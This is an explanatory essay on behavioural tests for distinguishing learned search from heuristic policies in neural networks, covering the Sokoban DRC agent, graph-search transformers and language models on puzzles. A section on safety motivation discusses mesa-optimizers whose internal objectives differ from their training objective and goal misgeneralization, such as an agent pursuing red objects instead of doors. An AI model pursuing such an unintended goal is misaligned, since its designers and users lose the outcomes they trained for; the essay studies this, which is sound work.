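# Behavioral tests for telling learned search from heuristic policies in neural networks

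## Search, heuristic policies and the limits of behavioral evidence

Neural networks can learn to solve problems that seem to call for planning, such as chess positions, mazes and box-pushing puzzles. A network might do this by search, which means estimating where several possible courses of action lead and taking the best. It might also use a heuristic policy, a set of learned rules that pick a good move from features of the situation without comparing alternatives. The two methods can produce exactly the same moves.

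Researchers use behavioral tests to try to tell learned search from heuristic policies without examining the network's internals. They make the problem deeper or larger, allow the network more computation, or move the goal, and then observe how the answers change. The aim is to find a behavioral signature, a pattern in inputs and outputs that one kind of internal process should produce and the alternatives should not. However, most proposed signatures have more than one possible cause.

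### How a network comes to have a policy

A policy gives each available action a probability in every situation. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) uses the standard notation π: S → Δ(A), a function from the set of states S to probability distributions over the set of actions A. Neither the notation nor the training specifies how the network gets from a state to the probabilities.

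In reinforcement learning the network starts with random weights, acts in some environment and receives rewards. The network at the center of this subject, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) presented in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, has two outputs: the policy π and an estimate v of the reward still to come. The training program compares v with g, the reward that in fact followed, and changes the weights in proportion to

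(g − v) ∇ log π(a | h),

where a is the action taken and h the history of observations up to that point. If things went better than v predicted, the action becomes more probable in similar situations. If they went worse, it becomes less probable. Guez and colleagues ran this for up to a billion steps. They called the training "model-free" because they gave the network no simulator of the environment to consult and no planning procedure to follow. Whether the weights come to contain something of the kind anyway is what the tests are about.

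Supervised training also leaves open whether a network has learned to search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 15 billion chess moves, each with a value from the engine Stockfish 16. Stockfish computes these values by searching, but the network only has to reproduce them, by any method its layers allow.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

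Much of the argument has been about one network and one puzzle, Sokoban. In Sokoban, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. It pushes a box by stepping into the box's square, provided the square beyond is free, and it can't pull boxes. The level ends when every box is on a target. A box in a corner can't be moved, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

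The usual Sokoban levels have a 10 × 10 grid, walls around the edge and four boxes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with a reward of −0.1 for each move, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again and +10 for finishing the level. These rewards can mislead a short-sighted player, because pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target gives an immediate reward but may block the way for the other three.

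The network is the DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each of its layers keeps a grid of memory cells laid out like the board and updates each cell from the cells around it. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs the stack three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of calculation in sequence. Its memory carries over between moves, so it can continue an unfinished calculation at the next move. An ordinary feed-forward network has no such memory and starts afresh for each move, with one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

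After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3), a network with no built-in planning machinery, solved 99% of Sokoban levels not seen in training. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and I2A, an agent whose architecture was designed to simulate futures, solved 84% in the same framework. Because the DRC outperformed an agent with built-in planning, people asked what the DRC had learned.

### Plans, search and four rivals

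Guez and colleagues said that their network plans, without defining what that meant. Taufeeque and colleagues later distinguished two things the word can refer to, plans and search algorithms. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search algorithm is a decision process that generates several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The evaluation may use rules of thumb or a partial model of the world, but the process must choose among competing plans.

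A network can therefore hold a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan "causally represented" when a simple model, such as logistic regression, can predict it from the network's internal state, and when altering that state changes the plan accordingly. This shows that the plan exists and drives the moves, but not how the network produced it.

Bush and colleagues use a looser standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. An agent that drafts one plan, detects a flaw and fixes it meets all three conditions but does not search in the stricter sense. Two teams using different standards could therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it plans.

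Suppose a network pushes the right box first on a hard Sokoban level. Search is one possible explanation, and a test has to distinguish it from four others.

The network may have memorized the pattern because this level, or one very like it, occurred in training. New levels test for this fairly well. Ruoss and colleagues could rule out memorization for their chess network because only 1.33% of their 10,000 puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, and the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It also reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The network runs without an external search program, scoring each legal move and playing the one with the highest score. But the lack of external search doesn't show what happens inside the layers that produce the scores, so the other four explanations remain possible.

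Or the network may apply general learned rules, such as keeping Sokoban boxes off any wall that has no target along it. Such rules work on new levels, and a large set of them can look very much like foresight. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a clear case in language models doing arithmetic. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The combined effects of many such neurons, each weak on its own, produce the answer 158. The team could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a heuristic of this kind. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and distinguished it from both memorization and a robust algorithm.

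A third rival is a special-purpose algorithm that is exact and general but does not search. In the game of Nim, for example, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can play perfectly by writing the heap sizes in binary, combining them digit by digit with exclusive-or, and making a move that brings the result to zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, that move is to take two from the heap of 3. This method wins from any winnable position, however long the game, without considering what the opponent might do next. Even good play at great depth is therefore not evidence of look-ahead in Nim.

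Plan refinement is the hardest alternative to rule out. The network holds one plan and improves it by local corrections, such as removing a step that runs into a wall or extending a path that stops short, without comparing complete plans. This process takes time, improves with more of it, and works on new levels, all of which people expect of search. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, and they thought their evidence was compatible with iterative refinement. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included four of the same researchers, gives a stronger reading in which path segments compete inside the network until the strongest suppresses the rest.

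These explanations can also be true together. For quantity comparison, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) says that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model.

### Why anyone wants to know

Interest in learned search comes largely from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

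Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded during training for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, meaning the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that the designers did not intend. A system that searches is a particular worry because it can work out actions that serve its goal, whatever that is, in situations that training never covered. A collection of heuristics would more plausibly break down there. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to produce a coherent goal, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

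"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimization as a property of a system's internal structure, "not a property of its input-output behavior". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimized it for that, but the cap itself optimizes nothing. On this definition, a behavioral test alone can make it more or less probable that a network is searching, but can never settle the question.

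### Trouble with the word "search"

Researchers also disagree about what to look for. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, argued that search inside a network is hard to define too. Textbook algorithms list candidate solutions and score them, but people often search differently. A chess master groups pieces into familiar formations, which shrinks the space of possibilities before any comparison starts. Or the master looks for threats, which are constraints that every good plan must respect, and may consider few complete plans. A network that searched over threats would never represent the rival plans an investigator was looking for.

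Architecture also limits search. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has a fixed number of layers and cannot send information back to an earlier one within a forward pass. It therefore cannot run a search in one pass that needs more sequential steps than there are layers. Any search it does run must be short, and is probably approximate.

*Searching for Searching for Search*, a reply to that essay, tried to define search in a way that would cover every case, but the definition was so broad that its author called it "useless". The boundary of search is unclear even for a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule but can be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". The same reply counts gradient descent as search, although it keeps a single option and modifies it repeatedly. By that standard plan refinement is also search, which eliminates one of the four rivals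 by definition. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of variations and must rely on heuristics, but those heuristics were shaped by years of working through such trees. The essay predicts that networks will be similar, a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts.

None of these essays reports an experiment, and their claims about what networks contain are guesses. Their conceptual point still seems right, and in practice it means that we can't answer "Does this network search?" until someone defines search narrowly enough that an answer could be wrong. The 2024 definition from Taufeeque and colleagues, which requires competing plans and selection between them, is narrow enough, and a network can do something impressive without meeting it.

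### The behaviorist position

Guez and colleagues knew that most definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model, and they declined to use one. Imagine, they wrote, a deep network trained to imitate a planning process with near-perfect fidelity. Should a definition deny that it plans? They preferred "a behaviourist approach to measuring planning as a property of the agent's interactions", and named three properties that a planning agent should have:

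- it generalizes with relative ease to new situations
- it learns from relatively small amounts of data
- it makes good use of extra thinking time

This is a sensible way to measure ability, since someone who wants levels solved has no reason to care what happens in the hidden layers. It becomes a problem when readers infer that a network searches because it behaves as a planner would, since the imitator in the thought experiment might be a bag of heuristics. Bush and colleagues raised this possibility about the DRC before they looked inside it, noting that its behavior might be the result of "complex learned heuristics".

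For the first property there is a real theoretical argument, which Hubinger and colleagues supply. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search when it runs costs f(x). Training spreads the rest over all N situations, while the network can direct its own search entirely at the one in front of it. Each situation then receives

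(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second stays constant, so varied environments favor networks that search. The argument, which Hubinger and colleagues themselves call a toy model, is weakest in assuming that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Sokoban looks like a varied environment because it has an enormous number of layouts, but its levels share many features, especially corners and walls, and one learned rule about corners works in all of them. The more the situations have in common, the less the argument favors search over rules.

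Thinking time has drawn more attention than any other property. Guez and colleagues gave the DRC thinking steps, which are extra time steps in which the network receives the same observation again and its actions have no effect. With these steps, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Data efficiency is the weakest of the three. In an experiment with restricted training sets, DRC(3,3) trained on 10,000 levels had a generalization gap (the share of training levels it solved minus the share of new ones) of 6.5%. The gap was 33.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. But DRC(3,3) also has about 300,000 more parameters and does about three times as much computation. Guez and colleagues then trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, without reinforcement learning, and DRC(3,3) again generalized better. They connected the result to earlier findings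 that architecture and the nature of the data drive generalization.

The same pattern appears in networks that nobody suspects of planning. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared ordinary convolutional networks of several sizes on a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Larger networks learned more from the same amount of experience and did better on new levels.

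Agents designed without look-ahead can also match agents that have it. Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF, a model-free agent that learned each Atari game from about two hours of play. It performed about as well as EfficientZero, which picks its moves by tree search over a learned model, and needed at most a quarter of the running time. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) reports results competitive with general-purpose rivals across several benchmarks, without planning or simulated trajectories. These comparisons show that an agent can learn quickly for reasons other than search, but they do not prove that the DRC learned Sokoban without it, because foresight may matter less in Atari games.

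Another, simpler objection is that data efficiency describes training, whereas search, if it happens, happens in the finished network each time it picks a move. Two networks with identical weights play identically and search equally, even if one needed a hundred times more data to reach those weights.

### When a passed test is evidence

A pass is evidence for search only to the extent that searching networks pass more often than the others do. Suppose that search and its absence seem equally likely beforehand, that 90% of searching networks would pass some test, and that 60% of non-searching ones would pass it too. The probability of search after a pass is

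(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

So passing a test that nearly every searcher passes raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Passing a second test of the same quality, if it is independent of the first, brings the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%.

It is hard to make the tests independent because they can share a confound, which is a cause other than the one the researchers are testing for that produces or hides the same pattern. Plan refinement, for example, would confound a test with extra thinking steps and a test with longer levels in the same way. Ten tests that share a confound can provide little more evidence than one. Suppose that 80% of the non-searching networks that pass the first test also pass the second, while searchers still pass it 90% of the time. The second pass then multiplies the odds that a network searches by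 only 1.125, raising the probability from 60% to about 63%. If both groups passed 90% of the time, the probability would not rise at all.

With these numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Searchers fail 10% of the time and non-searchers 40%, so a failure lowers the probability of search from 50% to 20%. But this depends heavily on the 90% pass rate for searchers. A network that searches may still fail because it runs out of layers, or because it misperceives a board larger than any in training. If only 70% of searchers would pass, a failure lowers the probability to just 43%.

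A test that non-searchers rarely pass helps most. If they passed 5% of the time instead of 60%, one pass would raise the probability of search to about 95%, slightly more than seven independent passes of the original test would. Nobody knows these percentages, because researchers have established the algorithms of very few networks by other means. The 60% is also an average over four different rivals. New levels may eliminate nearly all the memorizers but none of the plan refiners, so how much a pass raises the probability of search depends on which rivals were plausible beforehand.

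## How accuracy falls as problems get deeper or larger

A simple way to look for search is to give a trained network problems that go beyond its training set and see how its accuracy changes. Guez and colleagues argued that an ordinary function approximator will struggle to make accurate predictions across a space as large as the set of all chess positions, whereas a planning algorithm can compute the answer for the current position. On this view, a network that still does well on problems needing more foresight than any in its training is probably planning.

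The inference has three premises:

- Heuristic policies fail on problems beyond the range of their training.
- Search keeps working there.
- The new problems need more look-ahead than the training problems did.

None of these holds in general.

### Four ways for a problem to grow

Depth is the number of steps ahead that a player must consider to choose correctly. A problem's size (the number of squares, boxes or points), the number of choices at each step, and the length of the solution can each grow while depth stays the same. A corridor of 50 squares has a long solution but no depth, because there is only one way to go. A mate-in-two chess problem has a very short solution, but a player may have thirty legal moves to consider at each turn.

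Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave depth an exact definition for graphs. Their network receives a list of points with one-way connections between them, a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a route to the goal. Let P be the correct path, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths that leave the start and share nothing else with P. The lookahead is then

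L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|).

A network can stop looking ahead once it reaches the goal or once every wrong path has ended, so the lookahead is the shorter of these two distances. If the correct path has 12 steps and the only alternative ends after two, the lookahead is two, even in a graph with 40 points.

### What each process predicts

Suppose a network runs a tree search with three choices per step and can evaluate at most 1,000 final positions, or leaves. Looking six steps ahead takes 3⁶ = 729 leaves, and looking seven ahead would take 2,187, so the search reaches depth 6. Raising the limit to 10,000 leaves extends the search only to depth 8, which takes 6,561. In general, a search limited to B leaves with b choices per step reaches a depth of log B / log b, rounded down. Accuracy should stay high up to that depth and then drop to the level the network's rules of thumb achieve on unfinished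 positions. The drop should also come earlier when there are more choices. With 1,000 leaves, it comes after depth 9 for two choices per step and after depth 3 for ten.

A heuristic policy has no such edge. If it picks an acceptable move with probability p at each step, it completes a solution of d steps with probability

p^d.

At p = 0.98 this gives 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50. The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that one error makes the whole solution fail. It depends on the length of the solution, not on depth. A network that searches before every move but errs 2% of the time would follow the same curve, so a steady decline on longer problems does not distinguish learned search from a heuristic policy.

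The number of layers also limits how far ahead a network can compute. If each layer passes information one step along a path, nine layers can connect a choice with a consequence at most nine steps away. But if each layer joins stretches that earlier layers have covered, the reach can double with each layer, and nine layers could in principle cover 2⁹ = 512 steps.

The following table compares the four cases for problems whose solutions are as long as the problems are deep.

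| Process | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 3 choices per step, 1,000 leaves | within reach | too deep | too deep | too deep |
| Policy with p = 0.98 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| Nine layers, one step per layer | within reach | too deep | too deep | too deep |
| Nine layers, reach doubles per layer | within reach | within reach | within reach | within reach |

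Tree search is among the first methods to fail as problems get deeper or larger, so accuracy that declines only gradually is weak evidence of it unless the computing budget is large. Practical search programs can solve larger problems by ignoring unpromising branches, but they still need time. Guez and colleagues ran a tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves, and it solved 94% of the hardest Sokoban levels in 10 hours. A larger DRC, which runs its nine layers once per move, solved 80% in under 48 minutes on its own. A network that searches within a few layers has a far smaller computing budget than the external search program.

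Heuristics need not fail on larger problems. The rule "never push a box into a corner without a target" works as well on a 40 × 40 board as on a 10 × 10 one. A convolutional network such as the DRC applies the same weights at every square, so any local rule it learns carries over to new squares. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of a maze of any size without looking ahead, as long as all the walls connect to the outer wall.

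### More boxes on the same board

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on Sokoban levels with four boxes, then tested them on grids of the same size with up to seven. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels. DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, and it solved fewer than 80%. They cited a reported loss of 34% for I2A under the same change.

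This comparison does not support the idea that agents with more look-ahead extrapolate better from four boxes to seven. I2A, which has look-ahead built in, did worst. The 34% comes from a separate study with somewhat different training, which may account for part of the gap.

It's also unclear how much deeper the seven-box levels are. A network that treated each box as a separate job and solved 99% of four-box levels would handle each box correctly about 99.75% of the time, so it should solve 98.3% of seven-box levels. DRC(3,3)'s accuracy fell several times more than that, so the additional boxes probably do interfere with each other. But they also leave fewer free squares to move in, which makes a level harder at any depth. A small drop in accuracy could mean that the network looks further ahead when it has to, or that most of these levels never required it to.

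### Larger boards and the zig-zag

The original DRC can't play on a larger board because its final layers accept only a 10 × 10 grid. To remove this limit, Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 replaced only those layers with small linear readouts, called probes, which extract a next move from the network's internal state at every square and combine the results. On medium-difficulty levels, the new output matched the old one on 77.9% of moves.

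They then tried the adapted network on a public collection of Sokoban levels:

- It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit the original grid, or 45%.
- It solved 38 of the 203 levels with one side longer than 10 squares, or 19%.
- It solved 64 of the 484 levels with both sides longer than 10, or 13%.

Size is not the only thing that varies between these sets, so the apparent decline with size may have other causes. The unmodified network solved 99% of new levels from its usual source, so the score of 45% on boards that are no larger must be due to the new output layer or the style of the levels. The network also did better on sets that people find easier, such as one made for children, and the sets in which it solved nothing were hard for the researchers too.

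These results also show that p^d can greatly underestimate accuracy when p is the rate of agreement with a reference player. The median solution in the network's training set takes 30 moves. If every departure from the original network's choice were fatal, the adapted network would complete only 0.779³⁰, or 0.06%, of such levels. It completes far more, so most departures must be harmless or reversible. In the formula, p has to be the chance that a move avoids a fatal mistake.

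Taufeeque and colleagues tested how far the DRC network could go using zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to take boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. A larger board has more and longer lanes, but the route remains obvious. The DRC solved every zig-zag level up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. On these larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes and then failed to find the rest of the way.

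Neither tree search nor p^d predicts this. Tree search should do well where each step offers only one sensible option, and p^d would give a gradual decline. A signal that moves one step per layer would produce a sharp edge, and the DRC's 3 × 3 filters pass information only one square at a time. But the DRC keeps its memory from one time step to the next, so if this were the explanation, extra thinking steps should have moved the edge outward, and they did not.

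Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in 2025. The DRC marks a planned route as a trail of activation that grows square by square from the boxes and the targets, and on large boards this trail faded out after 10 to 15 squares. They took the weights that update and maintain the network's memory and multiplied them by 1.2, without any retraining. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a maze-like level with dead ends, which it had previously managed at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30. (Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on the 40 × 40 level at 1.4.)

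A toy calculation shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the trail keeps 80% of its strength from one square to the next, and the network can't use it once it falls below 5% of its starting strength. The trail then reaches 13 squares. Multiplying the 80% by 1.2 gives 96%, and the trail reaches 73 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 112%, so the signal grows without limit. The real network caps its activations, so these numbers don't carry over, but its trail also reached further at 1.2, and its activity became chaotic at 1.4.

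The network therefore had a general procedure for finding routes, but failed at 16 × 16 because the signal was too weak to carry the procedure further. A researcher who saw only the moves would probably have concluded that the network had no such procedure, since a sudden collapse just beyond the training size looks like the limit of a set of memorized rules. Success up to 15 × 15 does not indicate search either, because a level with a single sensible route gives the network no alternatives to compare.

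### Transformers that learn to search graphs

Researchers can set the depth of each graph problem directly, which matters because large random graphs are usually shallow. When Saparov and colleagues generated graphs at random, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and greater lookaheads were exponentially rarer. They therefore designed a "balanced" set in which all lookaheads are equally common and simple shortcuts don't work. They also used star graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead away from the start and the goal is at the end of one arm.

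"Transformers Struggle to Search" trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 vertices. The network trained on random graphs did poorly on problems that required searching further ahead, such as 5 steps, even though its training data included some of these problems. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on random, star, and balanced graphs. All three networks had the same architecture, so these differences came from the training data.

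Saparov and colleagues then traced how the successful networks reached their answers. For each point in the graph, the network stores a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets. For example, if 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 is reachable from 3, the layer adds 5 to the set for 1. The researchers found this procedure in almost all the examples they examined from trained networks, but not in an untrained one. They call it search, although it works out where every option leads in parallel instead of making separate plans.

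Merging can double the reach at every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps. But a network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 generalized only to 13 and 14. Training had never rewarded it for merging the largest sets available, and it often failed to do so. This is the clearest counterexample to the premise that search keeps working beyond the training range, because researchers looked inside the network and found a general procedure.

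Low accuracy on large problems can also mean that training never found the procedure. Saparov and colleagues trained networks with eight layers and a fixed width, and fewer of the training runs succeeded as they allowed larger graphs. Making the network bigger did not reliably help. This failure is different from a trained network failing on problems larger than it has seen, and we can learn little about either from an accuracy curve that mixes the two.

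Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, worked out how far a transformer could look with ideal weights. They proved that a transformer with k layers, for any k from 3 up, can check before each move which neighboring points lead to the goal within a total of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. When the goal is further away, their network falls back on ordinary depth-first search, which means moving to any neighbor it has not visited and backing up when there is none. If it may write out its moves one by one, it will therefore still reach the goal eventually, at any distance. Greater depth would appear as more wasted moves, and a test that recorded only the final success rate would show a flat line. Two layers are enough for the depth-first part alone.

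### High accuracy from counting connections

A network can also do well on large random graphs without following paths. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points to decide which pairs of points are connected by a path. The networks almost always got every pair right on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, the share of graphs with every pair correct fell to nearly zero.

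The chain graphs are the same size as the training graphs and within the architecture's depth limit. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can triple its reach with each layer, so two layers can cover paths of up to 3² = 9 steps, the length of the longest path in a chain of ten points. The networks failed just as badly on graphs made of two separate groups of ten points, with every point linked to all the others in its group. Any two connected points in those graphs are only one step apart, so depth can't be the reason for the failure.

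Their analysis suggests that the network uses a heuristic: it counts each point's connections and treats two well-connected points as connected to each other. This usually works on random graphs, but on the two groups it would treat every pair of points as connected. A single wrong pair makes the whole graph count as a failure, so a score near zero does not mean that most pairs were wrong. Even so, a network that followed paths correctly should succeed on both kinds of graph.

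Ye and colleagues also showed that training favors the counting rule when it includes graphs with paths too long for the network to follow, because the network can't solve those graphs by following paths. When the researchers left such graphs out, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the path-following algorithm. So adding harder problems to the training set to encourage search can instead push a network toward heuristics.

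### Depth without a choice of route

In a star graph, the length of the arms sets the depth and the number of arms sets the number of choices, so the two are easy to vary separately. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave networks a star graph with a goal at the end of one arm and asked only for the first point on that arm. All arms look alike near the center, so a network can beat random guessing only by connecting the goal to the center.

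Each network trained at a single depth, with no written steps and no feedback except on the final answer. A small eight-layer transformer learned to solve problems up to depth 3 but failed abruptly at depth 4. Adding layers did not help, so the number of layers was not the limit. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, two much larger language models, reached depth 5 after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached depth 7 with its hidden reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than chance there, even for only one number of arms.

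The large models that trained at depth 5 also did better than chance on problems up to depth 8, but models that trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never did. The models could evidently carry out a longer computation than they could learn from right and wrong answers alone. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps, 20 training updates were enough for problems of depth 20. A ceiling at depth 5 is therefore better evidence of a limit in training than of a limit in what the finished network could do.

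On problems deeper than those in their training, the large models' wrong answers were mostly points further along the correct arm. Guessing would instead have produced the first point of a random arm. We would expect errors like these from a process that works backward from the goal and stops too early. Attention in the small transformer also fits this account. When the model solved problems with three or more arms, its attention concentrated on the connections between the goal and the start.

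Working backward along an arm is a good method here, but it involves no choice. Every point on the arm has exactly one predecessor, so the network never has to compare routes. This may be why larger models handled more arms easily but gained only a few steps of depth, since extra arms add more computation to forward search but little to tracing back from the goal. Xu and colleagues call the ability "latent planning", and their test shows that a network combines information from several steps away. But because a special-purpose algorithm solves the whole task, the test does not show search in the stricter sense.

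### Controls that make the test more informative

The most useful control is to vary depth while holding size fixed. General graphs allow this, since two graphs with the same number of points can have very different lookaheads. In star graphs, longer arms add points unless some arms are removed, which changes the number of choices. In Sokoban, the control would mean keeping the board, the number of boxes and the length of the solution roughly constant, and changing only how soon a careless push leads to deadlock. The standard "medium" and "hard" labels are no substitute, because they show only that a similar network failed to solve the level, for whatever reason. Guez and colleagues built their medium set from levels that a DRC(1,1) had failed to solve in ten attempts, and their hard set from levels that a DRC(3,3) had failed to solve.

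Scoring only the first critical decision also helps, because it removes the p^d effect. If a network chooses correctly at the start, a mistake on move 40 doesn't show that it lacked foresight. Recording which wrong answers a network gives, as Xu and colleagues did, is useful for the same reason.

Researchers can also build levels in which the greedy move is wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC makes such moves on some of the levels it fails, pushing the first box onto a target too early. A single set of these levels is not enough, since a network could learn to avoid the greedy move in general. A better test would use matched pairs of levels that differ only in one distant wall, so that the greedy move is right in one level and makes the other unsolvable. A policy that ignores the wall will make the same move in both and be right in at most one. Researchers could then move the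 wall further away to measure the effect of depth directly, without changing the size of the board.

Matched pairs would rule out memorization and purely local rules, but not plan refinement, which can also bring in information about a distant wall. Holding depth fixed while adding false routes that look promising until near the end would help separate refinement from search. A tree search has to use some of its computation on each false route even when the network's first plan was correct, whereas refinement needs extra computation only when that plan was wrong. For the DRC, this experiment would be more informative than another increase in board size. However, a network that examines all routes in parallel, as the graph transformers do, might lose no accuracy and look just like a plan refiner.

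## Language models on larger puzzles

Researchers have also plotted large language models' accuracy against puzzle size, and many have taken the drop on larger puzzles as evidence that the models only match patterns and have no general procedure. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of these models, used results on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi to argue that even the newest models can't reason reliably beyond what they saw in training.

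A language model can search within a single forward pass or in the text it writes over many passes. Each pass produces one token (a word or part of a word), and everything written so far becomes input for the next pass. Within a single pass, the model might compare alternatives, but the number of layers limits how long that computation can be. In writing, it might produce one attempt after another, check them and keep the best, with each pass doing only a small part of the work. A model could therefore search competently in writing even if every forward pass only applied learned heuristics.

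### Reused fragments of solutions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about which person lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbors. To measure complexity, they represented a standard algorithm for each task as a graph with a node for every intermediate value. The length of the longest path through the graph is the "reasoning depth". This measure counts calculation steps, so it can be high even for a task that requires no lookahead, such as long multiplication.

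GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps did not change this.

Dziri and colleagues took each intermediate value in the model's work and checked whether the whole calculation leading up to it had occurred in the training data. It had much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. The models also learned shortcuts, such as finding the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two factors. They often got that digit right when the rest of the answer was wrong. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from training,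 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of known solutions instead of applying a general procedure. The shortcuts and the faulty steps support this well for the models of 2023. The fragment count is weaker evidence because it is only a correlation, and the most frequent fragments may also be the easiest to compute. The direct-answer tests provide evidence about what a network can compute without writing, and the tests with written steps provide evidence about whether it can carry out a calculation in text. The multiplication results are not evidence about search, either inside the network or in text, because a network can multiply perfectly without comparing alternatives.

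### Four puzzles and a collapse

The best-known study of this kind is by a team at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. They used four puzzles:

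- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forward.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
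- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked each move, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the reasoning models approached the size at which they collapsed, they began to write less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. This drop was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini. A simple search program would instead use more of its budget as the puzzle got harder.

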